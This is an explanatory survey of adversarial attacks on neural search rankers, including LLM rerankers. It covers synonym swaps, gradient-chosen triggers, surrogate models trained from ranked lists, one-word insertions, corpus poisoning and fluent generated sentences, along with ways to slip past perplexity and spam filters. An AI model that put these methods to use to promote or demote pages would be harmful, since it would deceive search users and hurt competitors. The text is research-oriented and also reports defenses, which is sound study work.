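# Attacks on neural retrieval and ranking models, and how to compare them fairly

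## What is an attack on a neural ranker?

An attack on a neural ranker is a change to a document's text that makes a search system rank the document higher than it otherwise would. A neural ranker is a neural network that scores how relevant a document is to a query, and users see documents sorted by that score. Researchers use "target document" for the document the attacker wants to promote and "victim model" for the ranker under attack. The attacker may want to sell something or spread a falsehood, and needs little more than control over one page and some idea of what people will search for.

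The practice is older than neural networks. Early search engines scored a page largely by how often it contained the user's words, so spammers repeated those words. The conference tutorial *Robust Information Retrieval* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a hotel page that runs "best resort best resort best resort". This is called keyword stuffing, or term spamming, and filters that look at word frequencies catch it easily. Around 2019 researchers began to rank text with BERT, a language model trained in advance on large amounts of text, and search companies adopted similar models. These networks match meaning as well as words, but they share a weakness that researchers had already found in image classifiers, where a tiny change to the input can overturn the output. In 2020 Song and colleagues, who had full access to a BERT ranker, raised the rank of irrelevant documents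 by inserting optimised text. *Are Neural Ranking Models Robust?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compared neural rankers with older ones and found the neural rankers less robust in most tests. *PRADA* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first attack for someone who can see only the positions of documents in the results, and most later work on rerankers assumes the attacker has the same limited access.

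### How a search system orders documents

A large neural network is too slow to score every page in a big collection for every query, so search systems usually work in two stages. A fast method first picks out a few hundred or a thousand candidates, and a more accurate model, the reranker, then orders them. *Overview of the TREC 2019 deep learning track* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2020) describes a typical arrangement in which participants received, for each query, 1,000 passages that BM25 had chosen from a collection of 8,841,823. BM25 is a formula that rewards exact matches between words in the query and the document. It is fast, but it misses passages that make the same point in other words.

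The reranker greatly improves the ranking. *EMPRA* (Bigdeli, Arabzadeh et al., 2024) reports a mean reciprocal rank of 18.4 for BM25 alone on a standard set of queries, and 39.5 after a neural reranker reorders BM25's candidates. Mean reciprocal rank is the average of one divided by the position of the first relevant passage, given here as a percentage, with zero for any query that has no relevant passage in its first ten results. An attacker gains by changing the reranked order, since few users look past the first page.

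Attacks in this literature target three kinds of model. A cross-encoder takes the query and document as a single input, separated by marker tokens, so that the network can relate every word of one to every word of the other, and a final layer outputs a relevance score. It needs a full pass through the network for each query-document pair, so it serves as a reranker. A dense retriever turns the query and document into separate vectors and scores the pair by how close the vectors are. The system can compute the document vectors in advance, so a dense retriever can search the whole collection and replace BM25 in the first stage. An LLM reranker is a large language model that receives the query with a batch of candidates and writes out their order. *Led to Mislead* (Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues, 2026) attacks cross-encoders, an embedding model and the LLM reranker RankZephyr, which handles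 20 passages at a time and shifts its window by 10. A cross-encoder's score for a passage depends only on that passage and the query, but where an LLM reranker ranks the passage can also depend on the others in the window.

The two stages face different attacks. The survey *Robust Neural Information Retrieval* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2025) defines a retrieval attack as one that brings a document from outside the candidate set into it, and a ranking attack as one that moves a document up within the set. A ranking attack therefore assumes that the first stage will still retrieve the document after the edit. But an edit could raise the reranker's score while removing the words that BM25 had matched, and an experiment that reranks a fixed list would not show whether the document is still retrieved.

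### The task, stated formally

Let $q$ be a query, $L$ the victim's ranked list for it, and $d$ the target document. The attacker looks for a changed document $d^{adv}$ such that

$$\mathrm{Rank}_L(q, d^{adv}) < \mathrm{Rank}_L(q, d) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{Sim}(d, d^{adv}) \ge \epsilon .$$

Wu and colleagues defined the task this way in *PRADA*. Rank 1 is the top of the list, so a smaller number is better. $\mathrm{Sim}$ measures how much of the original meaning survives, and they compute it as the cosine between sentence-encoder vectors of the two texts. The survey by Liu and colleagues drops the threshold $\epsilon$ and instead adds weighted similarity to the quantity that the attacker maximises, so the attacker can accept some loss of meaning in exchange for a better rank. In *Led to Mislead*, Bigdeli and colleagues require the changed document to reach the first $k$ places,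 with $k$ set to 10, rather than merely rise.

Without limits, the attacker could replace the page with a perfect answer to the query. The limit on changing the page's meaning rules this out. Bigdeli and colleagues call the page's own content the payload and the inserted text the attack vector. The attack has to preserve the payload because an advertisement that ranks first but no longer advertises anything gains its owner nothing. Fluency is usually a less strict requirement, included as one term in the search for the best edit or measured afterwards.

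The edit budget, which limits the length of an edit, is a count of words or tokens that differs between methods. PRADA replaces words with synonyms, changing at most 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) in a passage and 50 in a full web document. *Towards Imperceptible Document Manipulations against Neural Ranking Models* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2023) presents IDEM, which inserts one sentence of at most 12 words and leaves the rest of the text unchanged. The average passage in the usual collection has 58 words, so IDEM can lengthen it by up to about a fifth, and PRADA can change up to about a third of it.

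Besides editing existing documents, an attacker can plant new ones, which researchers call corpus poisoning. Zhong and colleagues changed a passage one token at a time until its vector lay close to those of a whole group of queries, then added the passage to the collection. A planted passage has no original meaning to preserve and no earlier rank from which to measure a rise. The limit is instead placed on the number of planted documents, which experiments generally keep within 10% of the original number of documents in the collection, according to the survey by Liu and colleagues. Success rates for planted passages and edited pages therefore measure success at different tasks, even when they have the same name.

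### What the attacker can see

In the white-box setting, the attacker has the victim model's parameters and can compute gradients, which show how to change each token's vector slightly to raise the score. In the black-box setting, the attacker can only submit queries and look at the output. *PRADA* divides this setting into score-based attacks, where the attacker sees each document's relevance score, and decision-based attacks, where the attacker sees only the order of the documents. Public search engines return an order, so most attacks on rerankers are presented as decision-based.

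An order still gives away a good deal. If the victim puts one document above another, then it scored the first one higher for that query, and a list of 100 documents contains 4,950 such pairs. An attacker can use them to train a surrogate model, a stand-in whose gradients and scores are open to inspection. Wu and colleagues did this for PRADA in three steps. They sent a set of queries to the victim and kept the top 100 results for each; they labelled the first result relevant and the other 99 irrelevant; and they trained a fresh BERT model $f_s$ to reduce

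$$\max\big(0,\; 1 - f_s(q, d^{+}) + f_s(q, d^{-})\big),$$

where $d^{+}$ is the document with the relevant label and $d^{-}$ one without it. The loss falls to zero once the surrogate scores $d^{+}$ at least one point above $d^{-}$. Liu, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Order-Disorder*, sampled pairs from all over the top of the list instead, and their surrogate agreed with the victim on 77.2% of the top ten passages.

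PRADA succeeded nearly as often with a surrogate, a model that stands in for the victim, as with white-box access to the victim itself. The tutorial by Liu and colleagues reports success rates of 91.4% and 94.4% respectively. But that surrogate was trained with thousands of queries. In *EMPRA*, Bigdeli and colleagues measured how well different surrogates rank passages, on a scale where the victim scored 39.5 and BM25 scored 18.4. A surrogate trained on the victim's answers to 6,837 queries scored 37.0, and one trained on 200 queries scored 23.0. A model trained on a different public dataset, without querying the victim, scored 21.0. They call an attack surrogate-aware if it imitates the victim and surrogate-agnostic if it relies on a generic public ranker.

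The ranked order doesn't show the distance between scores. Two neighbouring documents may be almost tied or far apart, so an attacker who sees only the order can't distinguish an edit that raises a document's score without changing its rank from an edit that does nothing. PRADA has this problem because it queries the victim model after each synonym substitution and keeps the synonym only if the document's rank has improved.

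That loop also shows that attacks called "black-box" can differ in when the attacker may query the victim. IDEM chooses its sentence with a surrogate and doesn't need to test it on the victim while writing, whereas PRADA tests every replacement on the victim. *Led to Mislead* is less clear. Bigdeli and colleagues train a language model to write the inserted sentence and state that it needs no access to the victim after training. But their algorithm for generating the final text inserts each candidate sentence at several places, reranks every version with a neural ranking model, and keeps the version that rises furthest. The paper uses the same notation for this ranking model as for the one that supplied the training feedback. An attacker who can test many texts on the victim and publish the best has a clear advantage over one who must publish without testing.

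### The usual collection, victim and targets

Nearly all the experiments use MS MARCO, a dataset that Microsoft built from real searches. *MS MARCO* (2016) describes 1,010,916 anonymised questions from the logs of the Bing search engine and 8,841,823 passages from web pages. Attack papers usually draw their queries from its development set of 6,980. Often only one passage per query is labelled relevant, and no passage is labelled irrelevant. The TREC Deep Learning tracks, yearly evaluations that the US standards institute NIST helps to run, added smaller sets of queries with much fuller judgments. Each year had 200 test queries. Assessors judged passages for 43 of them in 2019 and, according to *Overview of the TREC 2020 deep learning track* (2021), for 54 in 2020.

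An attack experiment needs only a document's rank before and after the edit, not relevance judgments, so Bigdeli and colleagues could use all 200 queries of each year.

The usual victim is ms-marco-MiniLM-L-12-v2, a small public cross-encoder fine-tuned on MS MARCO. Liu and colleagues attacked it in *Order-Disorder*, Chen and colleagues used it as their representative victim, and both papers led by Bigdeli used it as their primary victim.

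Chen and colleagues also describe the two sets of target documents that have become customary. BM25 retrieves 1,000 passages for a query and the victim reranks them. Easy-5 consists of five passages from ranks 51 to 100, one chosen at random from each block of ten. Hard-5 consists of the passages at ranks 996 to 1,000. With 1,000 queries, each set has 5,000 targets. PRADA's original test instead used 200 queries, with nine targets per query from ranks 11 to 100.

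A target's starting rank limits how far an attack can raise it. Easy-5 targets start at rank 75.5 on average, so their average gain cannot exceed 74.5 places. For Hard-5, the limit is 997. These labels apply only to the victim model that produced the ranked list. When Bigdeli and colleagues tested the texts from *EMPRA* on a second cross-encoder, ELECTRA, the Easy-5 targets rose 136.1 places on average. A passage in the top 100 can rise at most 99 places, so many of these targets must have started much lower in ELECTRA's ranking.

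### How researchers measure success

Three measures describe the movement of the targets. Every query has the same number of targets, so a plain average over all of them will do. Let $n$ be the number of targets for all queries together, $r_i$ the rank of target $i$ before the edit and $r_i'$ its rank afterwards, and let the bracket $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equal 1 when the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of targets that rise by at least one place:

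$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\big[r_i' < r_i\big]$$

The top-10 rate is the share that start outside the first ten results and end inside them:

$$\mathrm{Top\text{-}10} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\big[r_i > 10 \ \text{and}\ r_i' \le 10\big]$$

Boost is the average number of places gained, and a fall counts as a negative gain:

$$\mathrm{Boost} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(r_i - r_i'\big)$$

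In an invented example, the query is "how long does a passport renewal take" and the attacker has five Easy-5 targets. The attacker edits one passage at a time, and the victim model ranks each edited passage against the other 999 in their original form.

| Target | Rank before | Rank after | Places gained | Rises? | Enters top 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 54 | 6 | 48 | yes | yes |
| B | 67 | 31 | 36 | yes | no |
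| C | 72 | 9 | 63 | yes | yes |
| D | 88 | 90 | −2 | no | no |
| E | 95 | 58 | 37 | yes | no |

Four of the five targets rise, so the ASR is 80%. Two of the five enter the first ten, which gives a top-10 rate of 40%. The gains add up to 182 places, so the boost is 182 / 5 = 36.4. Passage E counts as a full success for the ASR, although hardly any user would scroll to rank 58. This is one reason the measures can disagree about which attack is stronger. Many papers also report a top-50 rate, which would be 60% here.

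Perplexity measures the text and not its rank. A language model, usually GPT-2, gives each token $w_i$ a probability in view of the tokens before it, and for a text of $N$ tokens

$$\mathrm{PPL}(d^{adv}) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\Big).$$

A perplexity of 40 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among 40 equally likely tokens at each step. Researchers treat low perplexity as a sign of fluent text, and a filter could flag pages with high perplexity. An edited passage's perplexity is meaningful only when compared with that of the unedited passages. *EMPRA*, by Bigdeli and colleagues, reports an average of 37.3 for the original Easy-5 passages and 50.5 for the original Hard-5 passages, so an edited passage at 50 would look unusual only in the Easy-5 set.

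## How do word and trigger attacks work?

A word attack replaces words in the target document, and a trigger attack adds a short string of tokens to it. The survey by Liu and colleagues lists both as ways to attack a reranker, alongside prompt attacks. Among attacks from 2022, PRADA replaces words with synonyms, while Brittle-BERT and PAT add triggers of a few tokens. An attack published in January 2026 inserts or replaces a single word. Each method needs a way to choose where to edit the document and which token to put there, and the strongest version of each uses a ranker's gradients for this.

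### Using the gradient to choose a token

A neural ranker turns every token into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and computes the relevance score from those vectors. The gradient of the score with respect to one token's vector contains the rate at which the score changes with each number in that vector. One forward pass through the network computes the score, and one backward pass computes the gradients for every token.

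With an image, an attacker can shift each pixel a little in the direction of the gradient. This doesn't work for text, because a slightly shifted vector usually doesn't match any token. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) instead uses the gradient to estimate the effect of each possible swap. The paper attacks a classifier that reads text letter by letter. In one example, changing the last letter of "mood" to a capital P made the classifier label a world news story as science, with 95% confidence.

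Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, applied the same step to token vectors, which is the form that ranking attacks use. Let $e$ be the vector of the current token, $e'$ the vector of a possible replacement and $s$ the relevance score. Then

$$s(e') \approx s(e) + (e' - e)^{\top}\,\nabla_{e}\, s .$$

This is a first-order approximation: it treats the score as a straight line around the current token. The attacker computes the last term for every token in the vocabulary and prefers the tokens with the largest values. (Wallace and colleagues minimise a loss instead of maximising a score, which only flips the sign.)

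In an invented example, the query is again "how long does a passport renewal take", and the attacker has put the word "the" at the start of an unrelated passage as a placeholder. Each vector has only two numbers to keep the arithmetic short. The vector of "the" is (0.1, 0.2), and the gradient of the score at that position is (2, −1), so the score rises if the first number grows or the second shrinks.

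| Candidate | Its vector | Difference from "the" | Estimated gain | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| visa | (0.8, −0.1) | (0.7, −0.3) | 1.4 + 0.3 = 1.7 | 0.6 |
| passport | (0.9, 0.4) | (0.8, 0.2) | 1.6 − 0.2 = 1.4 | 1.2 |
| weeks | (0.5, 0.1) | (0.4, −0.1) | 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9 | not tested |
| banana | (−0.3, 0.6) | (−0.4, 0.4) | −0.8 − 0.4 = −1.2 | not tested |

The estimate ranks "visa" first, but when the attacker runs the two best candidates through the ranker, "passport" raises the score more. The estimate was wrong because the vectors of different tokens lie far apart, and the score doesn't follow a straight line over that distance. Attacks therefore usually use the estimate to shortlist tokens, then test those tokens on the model. When Liu and colleagues ran HotFlip as a baseline in *Order-Disorder*, they tested the 50 most promising tokens at each position.

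BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 tokens, so testing every token at each of three trigger positions would take about 90,000 forward passes. The estimate takes one forward pass, one backward pass and many fast multiplications. To fill several positions, attackers usually add beam search, which keeps a handful of the best partial triggers at each step instead of only one.

### PRADA: replacing words with synonyms

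PRADA works against a black-box victim, so its gradients come from the surrogate that Wu and colleagues trained on the victim's ranked lists. The attack starts by measuring how far the target document is from beating every other document in the list $L$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{RA} = \sum_{d' \in L,\; d' \ne d} \max\big(0,\; \beta - f_s(q, d^{adv}) + f_s(q, d')\big)$$

This is the hinge loss that trained the surrogate, summed over all the target's rivals, with a margin $\beta$ that is usually 1. Suppose the target scores 2.0 and its three rivals score 2.5, 1.4 and 0.2. The first rival adds 1.5 to the loss, the second adds 0.4, and the third adds nothing because the target outscores it by more than the margin of 1. The loss is 1.9, and the attacker wants to lower it.

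The next step is to find the words that matter most. PRADA gives each token $h_i$ an importance score, the squared length of the loss gradient at that token's vector:

$$I_{h_i} = \left\lVert \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{RA}}{\partial e_{h_i}} \right\rVert_2^2$$

A gradient of (2, −1) gives an importance of 5, and one of (0.3, 0.4) gives 0.25. PRADA selects the most important tokens, up to its edit budget.

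It then moves those tokens' vectors in three steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss. The moved vectors don't correspond to real words, but they show what kind of word would help. For each important word, PRADA collects synonyms from a set of "counter-fitted" word vectors, which other researchers adjusted so that only words with similar meanings lie close together. It picks the synonym closest to the moved vector and keeps it only if the victim then ranks the document higher. With a budget of 50 tokens, an attack on one web document can take up to 50 queries to the victim, in addition to the queries used to train the surrogate.

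Wu and colleagues give an example with the odd query "government does do" and a page about Japan's system of government. PRADA made swaps such as "today" to "currently" and "useful" to "helpful", and the page rose from rank 60 to rank 35. Some swaps damaged the grammar, changing "constitutional monarchy" to "constitution monarchy" and the pronoun for the constitution from "it" to "he".

Wu and colleagues reported in 2022 that PRADA raised the rankings of 96.7% of web documents while changing 4.0% of their words. Term spamming, which here overwrote part of the text, raised 93.1% and changed 12.8%. On short passages, term spamming succeeded more often, at 99.5% compared with 91.4% for PRADA. They suggested that a short passage offers too few words to choose from. PRADA therefore had the highest success rate only on long documents, although it changed far fewer words in both cases.

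They also removed parts of the method one at a time and measured the success rate on web documents. Choosing the words at random instead of by importance lowered the rate from 96.7% to 86.1%, while moving the vectors at random instead of along the gradient lowered it only to 94.7%. Dropping the last step and replacing every important word with whatever lay nearest to its moved vector lowered it to 39.6%. Most of the success therefore comes from the last step, which tries synonyms and keeps those that help. Because that step both restricts replacements to synonyms and checks them on the real victim, the experiment can't show which of the two matters more.

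### Brittle-BERT: adding the tokens that the gradient favours

*BERT Rankers are Brittle* (Wang, Lyu and Anand, 2022) assumes white-box access. Its method, which later papers call Brittle-BERT, adds a few placeholder tokens to the document, then repeatedly replaces them using the HotFlip step with beam search until the score stops improving. The only limit is the number of added tokens, at most 20, and the search does not reward fluent text.

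The same search can push a document down the ranking if the attacker reverses its goal. A business could do this to a competitor if it found a way to add text to the competitor's page.

The method also has local and global versions. The local attack finds new tokens for each pair of query and document. The global attack looks for one set of tokens that works across a collection of queries, by averaging the score over all the queries before each step. The global version comes from the universal triggers of Wallace and colleagues, who found that putting the three words "zoning tapping fiennes" in front of positive film reviews cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. A global trigger is weaker than a local one, but the attacker doesn't need to know the query in advance.

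Wang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT rankers on MS MARCO passages and on ClueWeb09, a collection of longer web pages. For each query, they tried to promote ten documents from ranks 51 to 100 and demote ten from the top 50. On the passages, adding three tokens was enough on average to lift a document into the top three or push a highly ranked one into the bottom six or so. The web pages were harder to move, but seven tokens still produced more than 90% of the largest possible shift. These are white-box results, so they show how fragile the ranker is to an attacker who has its parameters. To use this method on a black-box victim, the attacker must first find the tokens on a surrogate, and they may not work on the victim.

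About half of the tokens that promoted documents were words from the query, as expected of a relevance model. Some others recurred across queries on unrelated topics. Words about natural disasters, such as "tornadoes" and "hurricane", often raised a document's score. The global attack on ClueWeb09 chose "earthquakes", "childbirth", "tornadoes", "Wikipedia" and a misspelling of "Hinduism". The most striking demotion token was "acceptable", which lowered the scores of relevant pages for many different queries. Adding the five most frequent demotion tokens to every top-ranked page lowered them by 83 places on average, slightly more than the 79 places that the global attack achieved.

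Wang and colleagues found that these words were neither common in the collection nor statistically linked with relevance. They suspected a bias from BERT's original training, the fine-tuning data or both, since some of the favoured topics also appeared in the queries, but they did not determine the cause.

### PAT: triggers with a disguise

PAT (Pairwise Anchor-based Trigger), from *Order-Disorder* by Liu and colleagues, also puts a trigger at the start of the document, but it is built for a black-box victim and tries to make the trigger look natural. Liu and colleagues first trained the surrogate, which the paper calls an imitation model, on Natural Questions, a set of Google searches with answers from Wikipedia, so that the attacker wouldn't need the victim's own training data. The surrogate then learned from the victim's results.

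The anchor is a text that the victim already ranks highly for the query. In the experiments it consists of the top three passages joined together. The search looks for a trigger that makes the surrogate prefer the target document to this anchor. It uses a language model to write the trigger from left to right, and each new word takes three steps:

1. The language model gives every word in its vocabulary a score for how well it would continue the trigger. PAT adds a bonus to words from the anchor and to words that the surrogate links with the query.
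2. The gradient of the surrogate's ranking loss adjusts these scores, so that words that help against the anchor become more likely.
3. PAT takes the most likely words and ranks them by a weighted sum of three terms.

With $t$ for the trigger so far, including the new word, and $p$ for the target passage, the sum is

$$s(q, t) + \lambda_1 \log P(t) + \lambda_2\, f_{nsp}(p, t) .$$

The first term is the surrogate's relevance score. The second is the language model's log-probability for the trigger, which rewards fluency. The third comes from next-sentence prediction, one of BERT's original training tasks, in which the model estimates whether one text naturally follows another. PAT uses that estimate to keep the trigger close to the passage in content. In the experiments, the second term had a weight of 0.1 and the third had a weight of 0.8. The search keeps the ten best partial triggers and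 stops at six words.

In this formula the relevance term compares the query with the trigger alone, so PAT tends to produce triggers that look like short answers on their own. In one of the paper's examples, the query was "what type of eruption does pavolf have", a misspelling of the volcano Pavlof, and the target was a passage about the French and Indian War at rank 998. PAT's trigger, "is known as torvolf", lifted the passage to rank 65. The invented word "torvolf" shares its last letters with the misspelled name, which probably helped it match the query. Without the fluency term, the search produced "type known as torvolf", which lifted the passage to rank 6.

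In the main experiment, Liu and colleagues attacked the five lowest-ranked of 1,000 passages for each query. Against the MiniLM cross-encoder, PAT raised 92.2% of them and moved 15.2% into the top 100, with an average gain of 373 places. Without its two disguise terms, PAT moved 33.4% into the top 100, with an average gain of 557 places. Liu and colleagues write in the introduction that nearly 40% of such passages reached the top 100, but only variants that lacked a disguise term came near that figure. Query+, which puts the query in front of the passage, did far better than any version of PAT. Liu and colleagues argued for PAT on the grounds that it is harder to detect.

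### The one-word attack

Karmakar, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *One Word is Enough*, asked how far an attacker can get with a single word. Their method chooses the word without looking at the ranker at all. If the query has $k$ words with vectors $\mathbf{v}(q_1), \dots, \mathbf{v}(q_k)$, it takes their average,

$$\mathbf{v}(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{v}(q_i),$$

and finds the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity with that average. Karmakar and colleagues call this word the "query center". The vectors are the counter-fitted ones that PRADA also uses for its synonyms. The paper introduces the query center as the most influential word of the query, but the formula searches the whole vocabulary, so the result need not be one of the user's own words. The average also gives every query word the same weight, so that "does" counts as much as "passport".

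The paper tests three ways to place the word. The first inserts it at the start of the document. The second finds the word in the document that is most similar to the query center and replaces it. The third uses the ranker's gradients. For each token $t_i$ in the document it computes

$$I(t_i) = \left\lVert \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{rank}}{\partial e_{t_i}} \right\rVert_2^2 ,$$

which is PRADA's importance score, except that the gradient comes from the victim itself. It then inserts the query center at each of the 20 positions with the highest values, one at a time, has the victim score all 20 versions and keeps the best one.

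The experiments used the top 100 BM25 passages for the TREC 2019 and 2020 queries and two rerankers, one built on BERT and one on T5, another pre-trained language model. These were the success rates on the 2019 queries:

| Placement of the word | Access to the ranker | BERT reranker | T5 reranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert at the start | none | 56.6% | 57.5% |
| Replace the most similar word | none | 38.1% | 53.8% |
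| Insert at the best of 20 positions | parameters and scores | 91.0% | 65.2% |

The first two versions need only the query and the document, less than any of the other attacks here. A success rate above 50% is high for a one-word attack with no access to the model, but on the BERT reranker documents gained an average of only 8.2 places with insertion at the start and 13.0 with the gradient version. PRADA, which the paper also ran with white-box access, gained more places on that reranker but changed about eight times as many tokens.

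The gradient's contribution to the 91.0% is unclear, because the third version also tests 20 positions on the victim and keeps the best result, which alone would raise the success rate. Testing 20 randomly chosen positions would separate the two effects, but the paper doesn't include this test.

The attack worked best on passages ranked from about 40 to 80. Karmakar and colleagues suggest that passages near the top already have scores close to the maximum, and that those at the bottom are too far from the topic for one word to help.

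### Does the start of the document matter most?

Triggers usually go at the start of a document, and the main evidence for this choice comes from Wang and colleagues. They added tokens to ClueWeb09 documents in six places: the start, the middle, the end, random positions, and the positions where the original tokens had the highest or the lowest gradients. Tokens at the start shifted the rank much more than tokens anywhere else. BERT reads at most 512 tokens, so the experiment truncated longer pages, and "the end" meant the end of the truncated text.

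Truncation may also explain why, in the PRADA paper, replacing words with random ones worked better at the start of a web document than at the end. Wu and colleagues used this method as a crude baseline. Replacing the first 50 words raised a document's rank in 65.9% of cases, while replacing the last 50 did so in only 10.7%. Web documents in that collection average 1,129 words, so the model may never have read the last 50. Passages fit into the model whole, and replacing their first 20 words raised their rank in 9.3% of cases, compared with 20.7% for the last 20.

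Other attacks give mixed results on where to place the added text. In *Order-Disorder*, PAT without its disguise terms brought 33.4% of the passages into the top 100 with the trigger at the front, 26.6% with it in the middle and 24.0% with it at the end. The full PAT did slightly better at the end (17.2%) than at the front (15.2%). IDEM, by Chen and colleagues, picks a position for its sentence by weighing relevance against coherence. It chose the start for 83.9% of the Easy-5 passages when its surrogate closely imitated the victim, and for 22.3% when the surrogate was trained on other data.

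More recent work on unmanipulated documents suggests that the preference for early text depends on the type of model. *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap* (2025) grouped questions by where the answer appears in the passage and measured ranking quality on a scale from 0 to 100. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, a dense retriever, scored 85.2 when the answer began in the first 100 characters and 71.1 when it began after the first 500. The reranker bge-reranker-v2-m3 scored 93.5 and 94.5, so a late answer did not lower its score. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) moved one sentence of evidence through a document and found that all the dense retrievers it tested gave the highest scores when the sentence came first.

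The preference also seems to come from training data. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026) fine-tuned the same models on data with the evidence in different places. Models trained on early evidence gave the highest similarity to early evidence, and models trained on late evidence preferred late evidence. Training on evenly spread evidence made the preference much weaker. Nearly all the attack experiments use rankers trained on MS MARCO, where relevant content tends to come early, so part of the advantage of the start may come from the benchmark.

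These studies don't directly contradict Wang and colleagues, because a reranker can find a real answer anywhere in a passage and still react most strongly to stray tokens at the start. But the 2022 result came from one type of BERT ranker, so an attacker can't assume it holds for a newer model.

### What gives the edits away

The original papers mostly compared their attacks with cruder ones and found them harder to detect. At its strictest setting, a spam detector that looks for unusual concentrations of query words flagged 99.4% of the term-spammed documents and 19.2% of PRADA's. At a moderate setting, it caught 80% of the Query+ passages and 14% of PAT's, although a very strict setting caught 86% of PAT's. *Topic-oriented Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Neural Ranking Models* (2023) explains that triggers do well on this test because they change fewer words.

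Other checks gave less favorable results. For their IDEM paper, Chen and colleagues ran three of the methods on the same passages, using a surrogate that closely imitated the victim. They measured perplexity, counted errors with Grammarly, and asked graduate students whether each passage looked normal.

| Text | Perplexity (Easy-5) | Grammar and spelling errors per passage | Share of ratings "normal" |
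|---|---|---|---|
| Original passages | 37.3 | 1.80 | 0.69 |
| PRADA | 94.4 | 5.51 | 0.45 |
| Brittle-BERT | 107.9 | 3.74 | 0.50 |
| PAT | 50.9 | 2.40 | 0.55 |

PRADA's weakness is grammar, since a synonym may have the right meaning but the wrong form, as with "constitution monarchy". Brittle-BERT is noticeable because of its unrelated tokens, which raise perplexity the most. PAT comes closest to normal text, but it leaves a short phrase at the front that has little to do with the passage. The human ratings are only a rough guide, because the students saw 32 passages per method and rated nearly a third of the untouched passages as suspicious. Length also matters. When Wu and colleagues showed people whole web documents, participants judged 85% of PRADA's versions to be normal, compared with 88% of the originals.

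For the one-word attack, Karmakar and colleagues reported only that the edited text has a similarity of about 0.97 to the original. This is weak evidence that the text reads well, because a reader or a grammar checker could notice a stray word at the start of a passage even though it hardly changes the overall meaning.

Edits that leave traces can still be hard to filter out. In *Defense of Adversarial Ranking Attack in Text Retrieval*, Chen, He and colleagues (2023) built test sets with equal numbers of original and attacked passages, so guessing would be right half the time. A perplexity threshold classified 74.5% of the PRADA set correctly but only 59.7% of the PAT set. A model that judges whether a sentence is grammatical classified about 80% of each set correctly.

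Such filters can do more harm than the attacks on real search results, where most passages have not been attacked. The victim model's mean reciprocal rank was 39.2 without any attack and 36.0 with up to three attacked passages per query. Filtering by grammar lowered it further to 30.4, and filtering by perplexity lowered it to 27.3, because both filters also removed relevant passages. A classifier trained on examples of all the attacks, without the query as input, brought it back up to 38.5. But the classifier needs examples of the attack in advance. One trained only on PRADA's passages was right 99.8% of the time on PRADA but 50.1% of the time on PAT, no better than guessing.

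## How do attacks that write sentences or documents work?

Word swaps and triggers leave traces because the search chooses tokens for their effect on the ranker's score, with readability only as a constraint. In a line of attacks that began with IDEM in 2023, a language model first writes text that reads well, and a ranker then picks the piece that raises the document's rank the most. *Led to Mislead*, by Bigdeli and colleagues, compares older and newer attacks on the same passages. PRADA and Brittle-BERT raised perplexity sharply, but the four methods that generate text left it between 40.0 and 46.5, against 45.1 for the original passages. A perplexity filter could therefore hardly distinguish their output from the originals.

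These methods differ mainly in when, or whether, they use a ranker. IDEM and EMPRA generate text first and use a ranker afterwards. AttChain uses one between drafts, CRAFT uses one to train the text generator, and FSAP doesn't use one.

### IDEM: a sentence that links query and document

IDEM uses BART, a language model that can fill gaps in a text. BART's developers cut stretches out of ordinary texts, replaced each with a single marker and trained the model to restore the missing words. One marker can stand for any number of words, so BART can fill a gap with a whole sentence.

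Chen and colleagues place the query first and the target document last, with a short lead-in phrase and a gap between them. BART reads both sides of the gap, so the sentence it writes there tends to connect the query and the document. This step does not optimize for a higher rank. To get variety, IDEM samples each token from BART's 50 most likely choices. It generates 50 sentences at a time, discards any longer than 12 words, and stops once it has 500.

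IDEM then tries every sentence in every gap between the document's sentences, as well as at the start and the end. A passage of four sentences has five such places, so 500 sentences produce 2,500 candidate documents. Each candidate gets a coherence score from next-sentence prediction, the BERT task that PAT also uses. Let $s_u$ be the new sentence, $d_{1\to v}$ the part of the document before it, $d_{v+1\to |d|}$ the part after it, and let $\oplus$ mean joining two texts. Then

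$$\mathrm{coh} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[f_{nsp}\big(d_{1\to v},\; s_u \oplus d_{v+1\to |d|}\big) + f_{nsp}\big(d_{1\to v} \oplus s_u,\; d_{v+1\to |d|}\big)\Big].$$

The two terms check the join before the new sentence and the join after it. At the start or end of the document there is only one join, and so only one term. The surrogate model supplies a relevance score for the same candidate, and IDEM combines the two:

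$$\mathrm{score} = \alpha \cdot \mathrm{coh} + (1-\alpha)\cdot \mathrm{rel}$$

IDEM rescales each score so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1, then adds the two. The candidate with the best total becomes the published document.

In an invented example, the query is once more "how long does a passport renewal take", and the target passage advertises travel insurance. Two of the candidates might score as follows:

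| Inserted sentence | Coherence | Relevance | Total, α = 0.5 | Total, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Travellers often buy cover while they wait for a new passport." (at the end) | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| "A passport renewal usually takes about six weeks to complete." (at the start) | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.65 | 0.93 |

The sentence that suits the advertisement scores highest with equal weights, but lowering α to 0.1 puts the blunt answer to the query first. Chen and colleagues set α to 0.5 for Easy-5 targets and 0.1 for Hard-5, where the passages usually have so little to do with the query that relevance has to count for more.

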